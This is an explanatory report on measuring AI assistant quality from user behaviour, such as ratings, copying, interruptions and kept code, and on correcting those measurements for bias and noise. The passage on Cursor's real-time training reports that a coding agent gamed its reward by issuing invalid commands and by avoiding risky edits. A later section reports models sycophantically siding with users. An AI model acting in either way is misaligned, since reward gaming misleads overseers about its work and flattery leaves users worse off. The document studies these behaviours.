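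The chance that a user copies an answer they like depends on the request. People may copy facts into a document, but they rarely copy replies from a casual chat. Suppose users like 80% of both kinds of answer, and copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the chat replies they like. They would copy 40% of factual answers and 4% of chat replies, so factual answers would look ten times as good. Users would also have liked two-thirds of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied chat replies, so a developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong most of the time.

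The paper addresses this by training one model to estimate the probability that users like an answer and another to estimate the probability that they would act on an answer they like. But logs show only the product of the two. A 4% copying rate could mean that 80% of users like an answer but few of them copy it, or that 5% like it and nearly all of those copy it. The method gives unbiased results if it correctly divides uncopied answers into those users disliked and those they liked but didn't copy, which is difficult. The researchers tested it on existing rating datasets with simulated copying, so its performance with real users is still unknown. Users can also copy an answer because they are dissatisfied with it, for example to check it with a second chatbot.

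Regenerating an answer is similarly ambiguous. The user may have disliked the first version, but she may also want several slogans to choose from, or want to check whether the assistant gives the same notice period twice. ChatGPT used to ask whether the new answer was better, worse or the same, which helped to separate these cases.

It is even harder to interpret a user leaving the conversation. One user may close the window because she believes the answer, another because the assistant has misunderstood him three times, and a third because his train has arrived. A developer can learn a little more by checking whether the user soon returns with the same question, but can't see whether the user asked it somewhere else.

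### Gaze and mouse movement

How people read answers can also help predict which ones they prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse positions and, through webcams, the eye movements of 59 paid workers who were asking chatbots about topics they wanted to learn about. The workers compared answers from two models 695 times. A reward model that used only the text predicted their choices 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding both mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Adding only mouse data raised it to 63%, and adding only gaze data raised it to 61%.

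People tended to spend more time on the answers they preferred and to read further into them. The mouse was informative mainly because readers had to move it into the text box to scroll through a long answer. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which needed no scrolling. Mouse tracking would not work on a phone.

The 64% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Reading time is also ambiguous, since a confusing paragraph takes longer to read too. Even at 64% accuracy, the model would be wrong about more than a third of individual choices, so these data could support an average over many users but are weak evidence about any one answer.

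Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight small models. Predictions that used mouse data raised the models' average score from an LLM judge by 0.35 points out of ten, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. That is a modest benefit for tracking that many users would find intrusive, and the researchers worry that companies might do it without consent.

### Interruptions of AI agents

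Agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing code, give users more to react to. A user can stop an agent partway, refuse an action, or undo the result. Users interrupt agents for many reasons, not all of which indicate a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of the company's coding agent by apparent cause. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted.

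Interruptions also depend on how people supervise. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more than twice as likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

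A change in the mix of users can therefore shift the interruption rate even when the agent stays the same. Suppose beginners and experts each account for half of a product's turns. At the rates above, users interrupt 7% of turns. If a marketing campaign raises the beginners' share of turns to 80%, the rate falls to 5.8%, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. Comparing users with similar experience avoids this error, as does running an A/B test.

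### Pushback during a task

Users object to an agent's work in writing far more often than they stop it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

An LLM judge gave 87.5% of all the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, even though those figures suggest an agent that fails half the time. Human raters reached almost the same result on a sample of 100. Pushback seems to be an ordinary part of working with an agent, especially among these early adopters, many of whom knew exactly what they wanted and corrected small details. The success ratings may be too high, however, because the collection might be missing sessions that users abandoned.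 If an additional 20% of sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average would fall from 73 to 59.

Developers can learn more from pushback if they count each kind separately. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses four categories: the user corrects the agent, rejects what it did, interrupts it, or redirects it to a different approach. A correction points to a mistake or a misunderstanding, while a redirection may only mean that the agent's first attempt gave the user a better idea.

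*SWE-Together* (2026) combines such reactions into one score, counting explicit corrections fully and gentler nudges for less. For example, if a nudge counted for half (an invented weight), a session with three corrections and four nudges would score five. The benchmark replays real tasks with a simulated user, so different agents face the same requests and, as far as the simulation allows, the same person. It reports the score alongside the correctness of the finished code, which is sensible because an agent would also receive few corrections if nobody noticed its errors.

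### Accepted and reversed changes

Code editors that suggest the next few words have the simplest signal of this kind, because the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Cursor, the maker of one such editor, trained its suggestion model by rewarding suggestions that users accepted and penalizing those they saw but didn't accept. Without the penalty, the model could increase its reward by making suggestions all the time.

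The definition of a rejection is partly arbitrary. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that records a suggestion as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system therefore also records a rejection if the time runs out while the programmer is still reading a long suggestion or answering the phone.

For agents that write whole files, a developer can check how much of the code the user keeps. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the users' saved versions, and that users deleted most of the rest. A deletion or reversal may mean the code was bad, or it may mean the user had asked for an experiment, wanted temporary code to find a bug, or dropped the feature.

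Whether users keep code is also an ambiguous signal, and it doesn't show whether the code helped them. Users kept 65% of the agents' code when agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. The agents may have done better work when writing almost alone, or the users may have checked it less carefully. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation, as it found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code that agents had written almost alone.

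Despite these problems, behavioural signals can improve a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor's engineers train a coding agent on users' reactions and release a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept the agent's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The new version was also 10% faster, which may explain some of the change in users' reactions.

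The agent also learned to exploit gaps in the signal. The engineers at first discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it began to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers counted the invalid commands as failures and changed the reward to stop the number of edits from collapsing. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit shows them what to fix. That is a fair point about faults that users notice, but to catch the second exploit, the engineers had to monitor how often the agent made edits, which no individual user's reaction would have revealed.

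## Correcting for missing ratings, error and disagreement

The hypothetical assistant receives 10,000 ratings a week, and 80% of them are thumbs-up. If the rated conversations were a random sample, sampling error would be about 0.8 percentage points either way. But users choose whether to rate. They also sometimes press a button they wouldn't press on another day, and two users can disagree about the same answer without either being mistaken.

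### How far missing ratings can mislead

An approval rate is misleading when satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to rate. If r₊ is the response rate among satisfied users and r₋ is the response rate among dissatisfied ones, then

true odds of satisfaction = observed odds × (r₋ / r₊)

An approval rate of 80% means four positive ratings for every negative one. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied users, there are eight satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, so about 89% of users are satisfied.

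| Who is more likely to rate (illustrative) | True satisfaction if 80% of thumbs point up |
|---|---|
| Satisfied users, five times as likely | 44% |
| Satisfied users, twice as likely | 67% |
| Both equally likely | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users, twice as likely | 89% |
| Dissatisfied users, five times as likely | 95% |

Without an assumption about the unrated conversations, the developer can infer almost nothing from the thumbs about satisfaction across all million conversations. The developer knows of 8,000 satisfied users and 2,000 dissatisfied ones. If everyone else was dissatisfied, true satisfaction is 0.8%, and if everyone else was satisfied, it is 99.8%.

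Published response rates are about this low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They left thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users put a heart on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages.

Those hearts also clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where users bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. A developer who counted hearts would therefore learn little about how the chatbot handled other requests, such as tax questions.

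Some people also rate more than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely than others to rate responses with a thumbs up or down. Of the 78 who had not used any of the feedback features, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason. More than half of those who gave thumbs ratings said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is far above the rates in company logs, so either people overstate how often they rate or a few frequent raters supply many of the ratings. The survey mostly reached young early adopters and does not represent all ChatGPT users.

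It is harder to say whether satisfied or dissatisfied users rate more. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users do. They cite a deployed system with 34% approval and an estimated true quality of 83%, but that estimate comes from an earlier publication of their own correction method, so it is weak evidence that the method is right. YouTube's viewers, by contrast, seem to have rated mainly the videos they loved. A developer shouldn't assume that its own product has the same bias as another.

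Changes in the share of positive ratings are more reliable than the share itself, but only while rating habits stay the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, reports that 75.7% of 42,857 thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024, compared with 73.4% of an equally large sample in November. It warns against comparing these levels with figures for general traffic, because users choose whether to rate, but treats changes over time as informative. The fall is much too large to be sampling error. However, the same fall would appear if satisfaction had stayed constant and dissatisfied users had become 13% more likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones. A small change to the rating buttons might cause such a shift.

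An A/B test removes most of this problem because both versions have the same buttons and the same mix of users. It can still mislead if the new version changes who rates, for example by writing answers so long that satisfied readers don't scroll down to the buttons.

### Random prompts, follow-up and weighting

Asking about randomly chosen conversations helps only if enough users answer. Suppose the assistant's 10,000 random prompts a week bring in 2,000 ratings, of which 80% are positive. That leaves 1,600 positive ratings, 400 negative and 8,000 blanks. With no assumption about the blanks, satisfaction could be anywhere from 16% (if all the blanks were negative) to 96% (if all were positive), apart from sampling error. The range is wide despite the random selection because users still choose whether to answer. If 80% of users had answered, with the same approval, the range would be 64%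 to 84%.

The prompt also has to reach everyone it is meant to cover. If it appears only after a user's third message, it misses people who gave up after the first answer.

Following up some of the people who didn't answer narrows the range further. The developer could pick 500 of the 8,000 at random and try harder, with a reminder and a question that takes one tap. Suppose 300 of them reply and 65% of those are satisfied. If the 300 are typical of all 8,000, overall satisfaction is

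0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 65% = 68%.

That still assumes the 200 who ignored the reminder resemble the 300 who replied. Without this assumption, the range is 47% to 79%, which is less than half as wide as before. A drawback of the reminder is that it arrives later, when people may have forgotten the answer or learned that it was wrong.

These results can also help correct the ordinary thumbs ratings. If the best estimate from the follow-up is 68% and the volunteered thumbs show 80%, satisfied users are about 1.9 times as likely as dissatisfied users to volunteer a rating. The developer can use that ratio to correct the weekly thumbs, and repeat the follow-up every few months or after any change to the interface to check whether the ratio still holds.

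Weighting is cheaper because it uses only the ratings and logs that the developer already has. Each rating counts in inverse proportion to the chance that a conversation of its kind gets one:

estimated satisfaction = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (response rate for conversations like i)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Suppose half of the assistant's conversations are about code and half are casual chat. Programmers rate 1.6% of their conversations, and 85% of those ratings are thumbs-up. Casual users rate 0.4%, and 60% of those are thumbs-up. Together they produce the same 10,000 ratings with 80% approval, but 8,000 of them come from programmers. Weighting gives the two halves equal influence and lowers the estimate to 72.5%. It also raises the sampling error to that of about 6,400 unweighted ratings.

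The method assumes that within each topic, people who rate are as satisfied as people who don't. If that is false, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose that in both topics dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate. True satisfaction is then 92% for code and 75% for chat, or 83% overall. The raw 80% was only three points too low because having too many programmers among the raters, who are more satisfied, partly offset having too many dissatisfied users. Weighting corrects only the first of these errors, so the weighted estimate is eleven points too low.

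Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on simulated feedback. They took chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored out of ten, counted scores of seven or more as satisfaction, and sorted the answers into 18 topics. The simulated users' response rate varied by topic, and in some topics they were up to ten times as likely to rate an answer when dissatisfied as when satisfied.

| Estimate | Satisfaction |
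|---|---|
| True figure | 62% |
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by topic | 38% |
| Statistical model with assumed response rates | 55% |

Weighting was almost exact when dissatisfaction had no effect on who rated, but it removed only about a third of the error when dissatisfaction did have an effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* reports a similar result on a different problem.

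That 2026 paper estimated an average over all of a model's answers by weighting only the correct ones. Its researchers also had the true average, so they could check the estimate, and they found that weighting removed between a quarter and a third of the bias.

The statistical model came closest, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It starts by assuming that roughly 7% of satisfied users rate and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. These figures don't seem to be available from a feedback dashboard, although Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can read them off any dashboard. A dashboard shows how many thumbs-up arrived, but calculating the share of satisfied users who rate also requires the number of satisfied users, which is unknown. The assumed 7% is also the average that the simulation used. When the simulated users had no bias towards complaining, the model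 missed by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5. The model is a good way to turn assumptions about response rates into an estimate, but a developer would still need a follow-up survey to justify those assumptions.

### Random error

Suppose users compare two versions, and a share p of them really prefer the new one. If a share e of votes comes out the wrong way round, because of a slip or a hasty reading, the observed share is

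p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.2, a true preference of 60% appears as 56%. The lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to six, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many votes to detect it (1/0.6²), or roughly 540 decisive votes instead of 190.

Random error also pulls approval rates towards 50%. If one in twenty thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were wrong, an observed approval rate of 80% would mean a true rate of 83%. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias.

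Asking the same person twice gives an estimate of the error rate e. If the errors are independent, the two votes match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e = 0.2. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same one 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, which would imply error rates of about 15% and 29%. These numbers are rough because only ten people took part, in 75 comparisons, but they suggest that a 20% error rate is realistic and that asking how much better an answer is helps to identify the least reliable votes.

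A changed vote isn't always an error, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions up to two weeks apart. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to answer erratically, while others had switched to a simpler rule based on fewer facts about the patients. A chatbot developer can use the same design, repeating some comparisons within minutes and others after a week. Reversals within minutes are probably noise, and any extra reversals after a week may be changes of mind.

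Asking people to explain a vote is a poor substitute for having them vote again. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases, and many praised the rejected answer. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference. The result doesn't show that 91% of votes are arbitrary, though, because some participants noticed the swap but said nothing, and others may have trusted the page over their memory.

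Noisy votes are also hard to spot after training. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels used to train reward models, the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between their scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Flipping the closest pairs did much more damage than flipping the clearest ones, and people are least consistent about close pairs.

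### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected if each person had rated at random with their usual mix of ratings. Suppose two people each give thumbs-up to 80% of the same answers and match on 84% of them. Chance alone would produce 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% agreement, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. If each had approved of half the answers, the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

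Agreement about which answer is better tends to be low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured it in two datasets of answer pairs, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs). The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that were left out of the published dataset because annotators disagreed too much. Agreement can be higher when people judge sentiment instead. Nam and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 for two researchers deciding whether programmers' messages were positive, negative or neutral.

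Low kappa can mean that people made mistakes or that they wanted different things. To tell which, a developer can compare how often users repeat their own choices with how often they match other users' choices. If users repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match other users only 60% of the time, most of the disagreement is a difference in taste. If they repeat their own choices only 65% of the time, most of it is noise.

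The remedy for noise depends on what the ratings are for. Taking the majority of three independent votes cuts a 20% error rate to about 10%, which is useful when the label on a particular answer matters, as in a test set. Collecting one vote on each of many prompts is more efficient for finding out which of two versions people prefer. In the example above, noise raised the number of single votes needed by a factor of 2.8. Majorities of three would require fewer prompts but raise the total number of votes by a factor of 4.8. Neither approach corrects errors that most voters share, such as a preference for longer answers.

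### When users want different things

Suppose 80% of the invented assistant's raters are fluent in English and 20% are still learning it. A new version writes more densely.

| Group (illustrative) | Approval of old version | Approval of new version |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent readers (80%) | 80% | 90% |
| Learners (20%) | 80% | 50% |
| Everyone | 80% | 82% |

The dashboard shows a two-point improvement, although the product is now much worse for one user in five. Collecting more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would only confirm the improvement.

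*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows mathematically that training on comparisons has the same effect. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. In its example, a college advice chatbot asks students whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather not, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

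Votes record which answer students prefer, but not how much it benefits them. In an invented example, 80% of students have high incomes and each loses one point from the annoyance of reading about the grant, while each low-income student gains ten points. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = +1.2, so mentioning the grant is better on average, but it loses the vote by 80% to 20%. If low-income students gained only two points, the average effect would be −0.4, yet every vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

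They also prove that if all pairs are equally common in the data, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model orders answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of users rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while 40% rank medium first, long second and short last. The medium answer wins 40% of votes against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%. The short answer wins 60% against each. The model therefore puts the medium answer first, even though most users prefer the short one. Without the long answer, the short one would come first. The medium answer is a compromise and may well be the better choice here, but the result depends on which answers the developer happened to include.

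Ordinary random error is less harmful. If it affects every answer in the same way, the model still learns the right order, given enough votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a system that measured strength of feeling could favour whoever held the most extreme views.

### How much disagreement there is

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight. They read samples of these pairs and judged why the annotators disagreed. Length was a factor in about 40% and formatting in 20% to 32%. In about a fifth, the request was vague enough for both answers to be reasonable. Factual or other errors in the answers were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Their conclusion that most disagreement is a matter of taste is plausible, but they inferred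 the reasons from the text and didn't ask the annotators to rate the pairs again, so some of these disagreements may be noise.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model dropped four places among participants in the US, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the leading model also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people.

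Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Average ratings in the US sample tended to be higher when 100 white Americans chose than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model in the US would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

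Datasets can also understate disagreement, because people can only choose among the answers they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about their preferences among answers written to express different values, such as religious and secular responses to grief. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched the values of only 41% of people. Four answers sampled from one model in the usual way included a traditional one just 15% of the time.

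To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" at once, which raised that share to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts. With several votes per prompt, a developer can see a 6–4 split that would look like a plain win if only one person had voted.

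### Reporting by group, modelling disagreement and personalising

The most direct way to address the language learners' problem is to report their approval separately. Their 2,000 thumbs a week are more than enough to reveal a 30-point fall. A group that supplied 1% of the thumbs would have a margin of error of about eight points, so only a large fall would stand out within a week. A developer who checks twenty groups should also expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group, which may mean collecting sensitive information. Grouping users by task or experience avoids some of that collection, and may be more useful than grouping by nationality because people within a country differ so much.

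A reward model can instead learn how much people disagree, without knowing who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. In their dataset, some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the training data didn't label which criterion each had used. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the models had detected the conflict. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the low end of the range, which favours answers that few people would strongly object to.

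Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether such models can pick out individual contested pairs. Given one contested pair and one that annotators agreed on, their best model identified the contested one 65% of the time, while ordinary reward models did no better than guessing. That is accurate enough to choose pairs for a person to review, but not to settle anything automatically. The model also can't identify which users are unhappy, so it would not reveal that the learners were struggling with dense prose.

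Personalising avoids having to choose one kind of answer for everyone, but it takes a lot of data about each person. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Someone who has ten conversations a week and rates 1% of them would need about thirteen years to leave that many ratings. A setting for short or long answers would be quicker, and length is the most common source of disagreement that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. Personalising suits length, layout and tone, where tastes differ and a wrong guess does little harm, but not facts such as the notice period for a rent increase, which don't depend on what the user wants to hear.

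Some choices, such as which version to release, have to be the same for everyone. For those, the developer can consider the average and also limit how far any group's approval may fall, for example to five points. The dense version would exceed that limit despite its higher average. The ratings can't determine where to set the limit, because that depends on a judgment about how much one group should lose for another's benefit.

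## Testing ratings against correctness and later outcomes

Even if every user rated every answer carefully, their ratings might measure only satisfaction. Testing this requires comparing the ratings with a separate record of what was true or what happened afterwards.

### How to audit a rating

The developer first has to specify which outcome the rating should measure, because closely related outcomes can change independently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A programmer's thumbs-up might therefore reflect faster coding fairly well but be a poor measure of how much software the firm finishes.

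An auditor also has to be able to determine the outcome that ratings are tested against. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers, then had people check a sample of the altered answers. The checkers judged the altered answer invalid in 92% of cases for hard technical questions but only 59% for creative writing, where swapping a name or reversing an event may not make the answer invalid. For stories and poems, a developer probably needs an outcome other than correctness, such as whether the writer kept the text.

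A random sample of 1,000 of the assistant's conversations would include only about ten with a rating, so drawing separate random samples of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers is more efficient. A third sample, of unrated answers, shows whether the rated ones are typical. Experts should judge each answer without seeing its rating, since they might search harder for errors in an answer that a user disliked. Later events can sometimes replace expert judgment, for example when a program has run for a month without failing.

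An LLM judge is cheaper than an expert, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it is less reliable on errors it couldn't have fixed unaided. Developers need users' reports most for those errors, so human reviewers should recheck a random sample of any automated audit.

The last step is to cross-tabulate the verdicts with the ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of rated answers are correct, and that users approve of 85% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rated answers, the developer would find:

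| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The chance that an approved answer is correct is

P(correct | thumbs-up) = (0.80 × 0.85) / (0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.68 / 0.82 ≈ 83%.

A thumbs-up therefore raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 80% to 83%. A thumbs-down lowers it to 67%, so errors are somewhat more common among thumbs-down answers than in a random sample. But 140 of the 200 wrong answers have a thumbs-up, so a team that investigated only thumbs-down answers would miss 70% of the errors.

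Approval also responds weakly to changes in correctness. With these rates, a drop of one percentage point in correctness lowers approval by 0.15 points. If a new version were correct only 70% of the time but its friendlier tone raised both approval rates by five points, overall approval would rise from 82% to 85.5%, even though the number of wrong answers would rise by half.

A small audit can show this. With 300 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down answers, the developer can estimate the percentage correct in each group, 83% and 67%, to within about four and five points respectively. To estimate correctness among all rated answers, the developer has to weight the two groups by their real shares, 82% and 18%, which gives 80%. A plain average of the 600 would give 75%.

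### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Programming suits such tests because software can check the results and researchers can time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short coding problems. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table combines the two kinds of help for three of the model types.

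| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Code suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 came first on every measure. The larger CodeLlama model seems to have saved people about a minute per task, yet they accepted and copied less from it than from the smaller one, and rated it less helpful. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds to arrive instead of five, which may explain why people used less of its output and rated it lower.

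The contrast between the two CodeLlama models is uncertain because each group had only about 25 to 35 people. Either the minute saved or the difference in acceptance could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for chat alone, where people using the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than those using the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%), without copying from it any more often. Participants also found chat significantly more helpful than code completion, although they performed about equally well with both. The experiment is good evidence that preference and performance can diverge, but it is too small to show how often they do.

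How often programmers kept the suggestions they accepted was a better measure than the acceptance rate. The researchers checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the order of the time savings. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so the acceptance rate includes some suggestions they only wanted to read.

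### Perceived and measured time savings

Experienced programmers can also misjudge something as concrete as their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, about two hours each, in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it, and they reported how long it took. The researchers estimated

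change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

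The measured times also came from the developers. Unless they misreported their hours differently under the two conditions, they could say well enough how long a task had taken, but they couldn't judge how long it would have taken otherwise. Users have to make the same judgment to answer a survey question such as "How much time did the assistant save you?" An AI developer would get better evidence by assigning versions of the assistant at random and asking each user how long the task took.

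The slowdown result is out of date. It came from developers using early 2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% among ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by an estimated 4% among 47 new developers (15% shorter to 9% longer).

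METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Missing data can therefore distort a measured outcome as badly as it distorts thumbs ratings, and here the missing tasks were the ones where people expected AI to help most.

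One way around this is to let everybody use AI and vary only the model. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A developer could compare two versions of its assistant in the same way and ask participants for a rating at the end, which would show whether the version they preferred was also more useful.

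Reported benefits also depend on which benefit people are asked about. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. These answers could both be right, because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth doing, such as building a dashboard nobody urgently needs. They may still be too high. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value, found public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

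### Users' preference for sycophantic advice

No test suite can check advice about a quarrel, and the advice that pleases the user may leave them worse off. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

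The Decoder, an AI news site, describes one of the questions, from somebody who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version in points on a seven-point scale.

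| Judgment | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

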